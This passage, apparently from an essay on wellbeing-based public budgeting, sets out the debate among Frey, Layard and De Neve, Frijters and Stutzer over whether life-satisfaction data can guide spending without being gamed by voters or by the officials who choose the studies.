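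Using the data only for debate weakens the incentives without removing them, because governments will still want the figures to look good if voters pay attention to them. Layard and De Neve would also ask how the budget should be divided after the debate, and they challenge their critics to offer an alternative that governments can use.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Frey's argument is mainly about a national index that voters use to judge the government, whereas the ranking that Frijters and his co-authors propose relies on estimates from past studies. One such study compared 3,362 Swedish lottery winners with people who had entered the same lotteries and lost. The participants did not know that their answers might one day affect a British budget, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

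But this moves some of the temptation from the public to the officials who choose the studies. In 1972 Britain made pupils stay at school for an extra year. Stutzer points out that one study found this raised their life satisfaction and another found it lowered it. Frijters and his co-authors put the second study on their list. A department that wanted money for schools would prefer the first.
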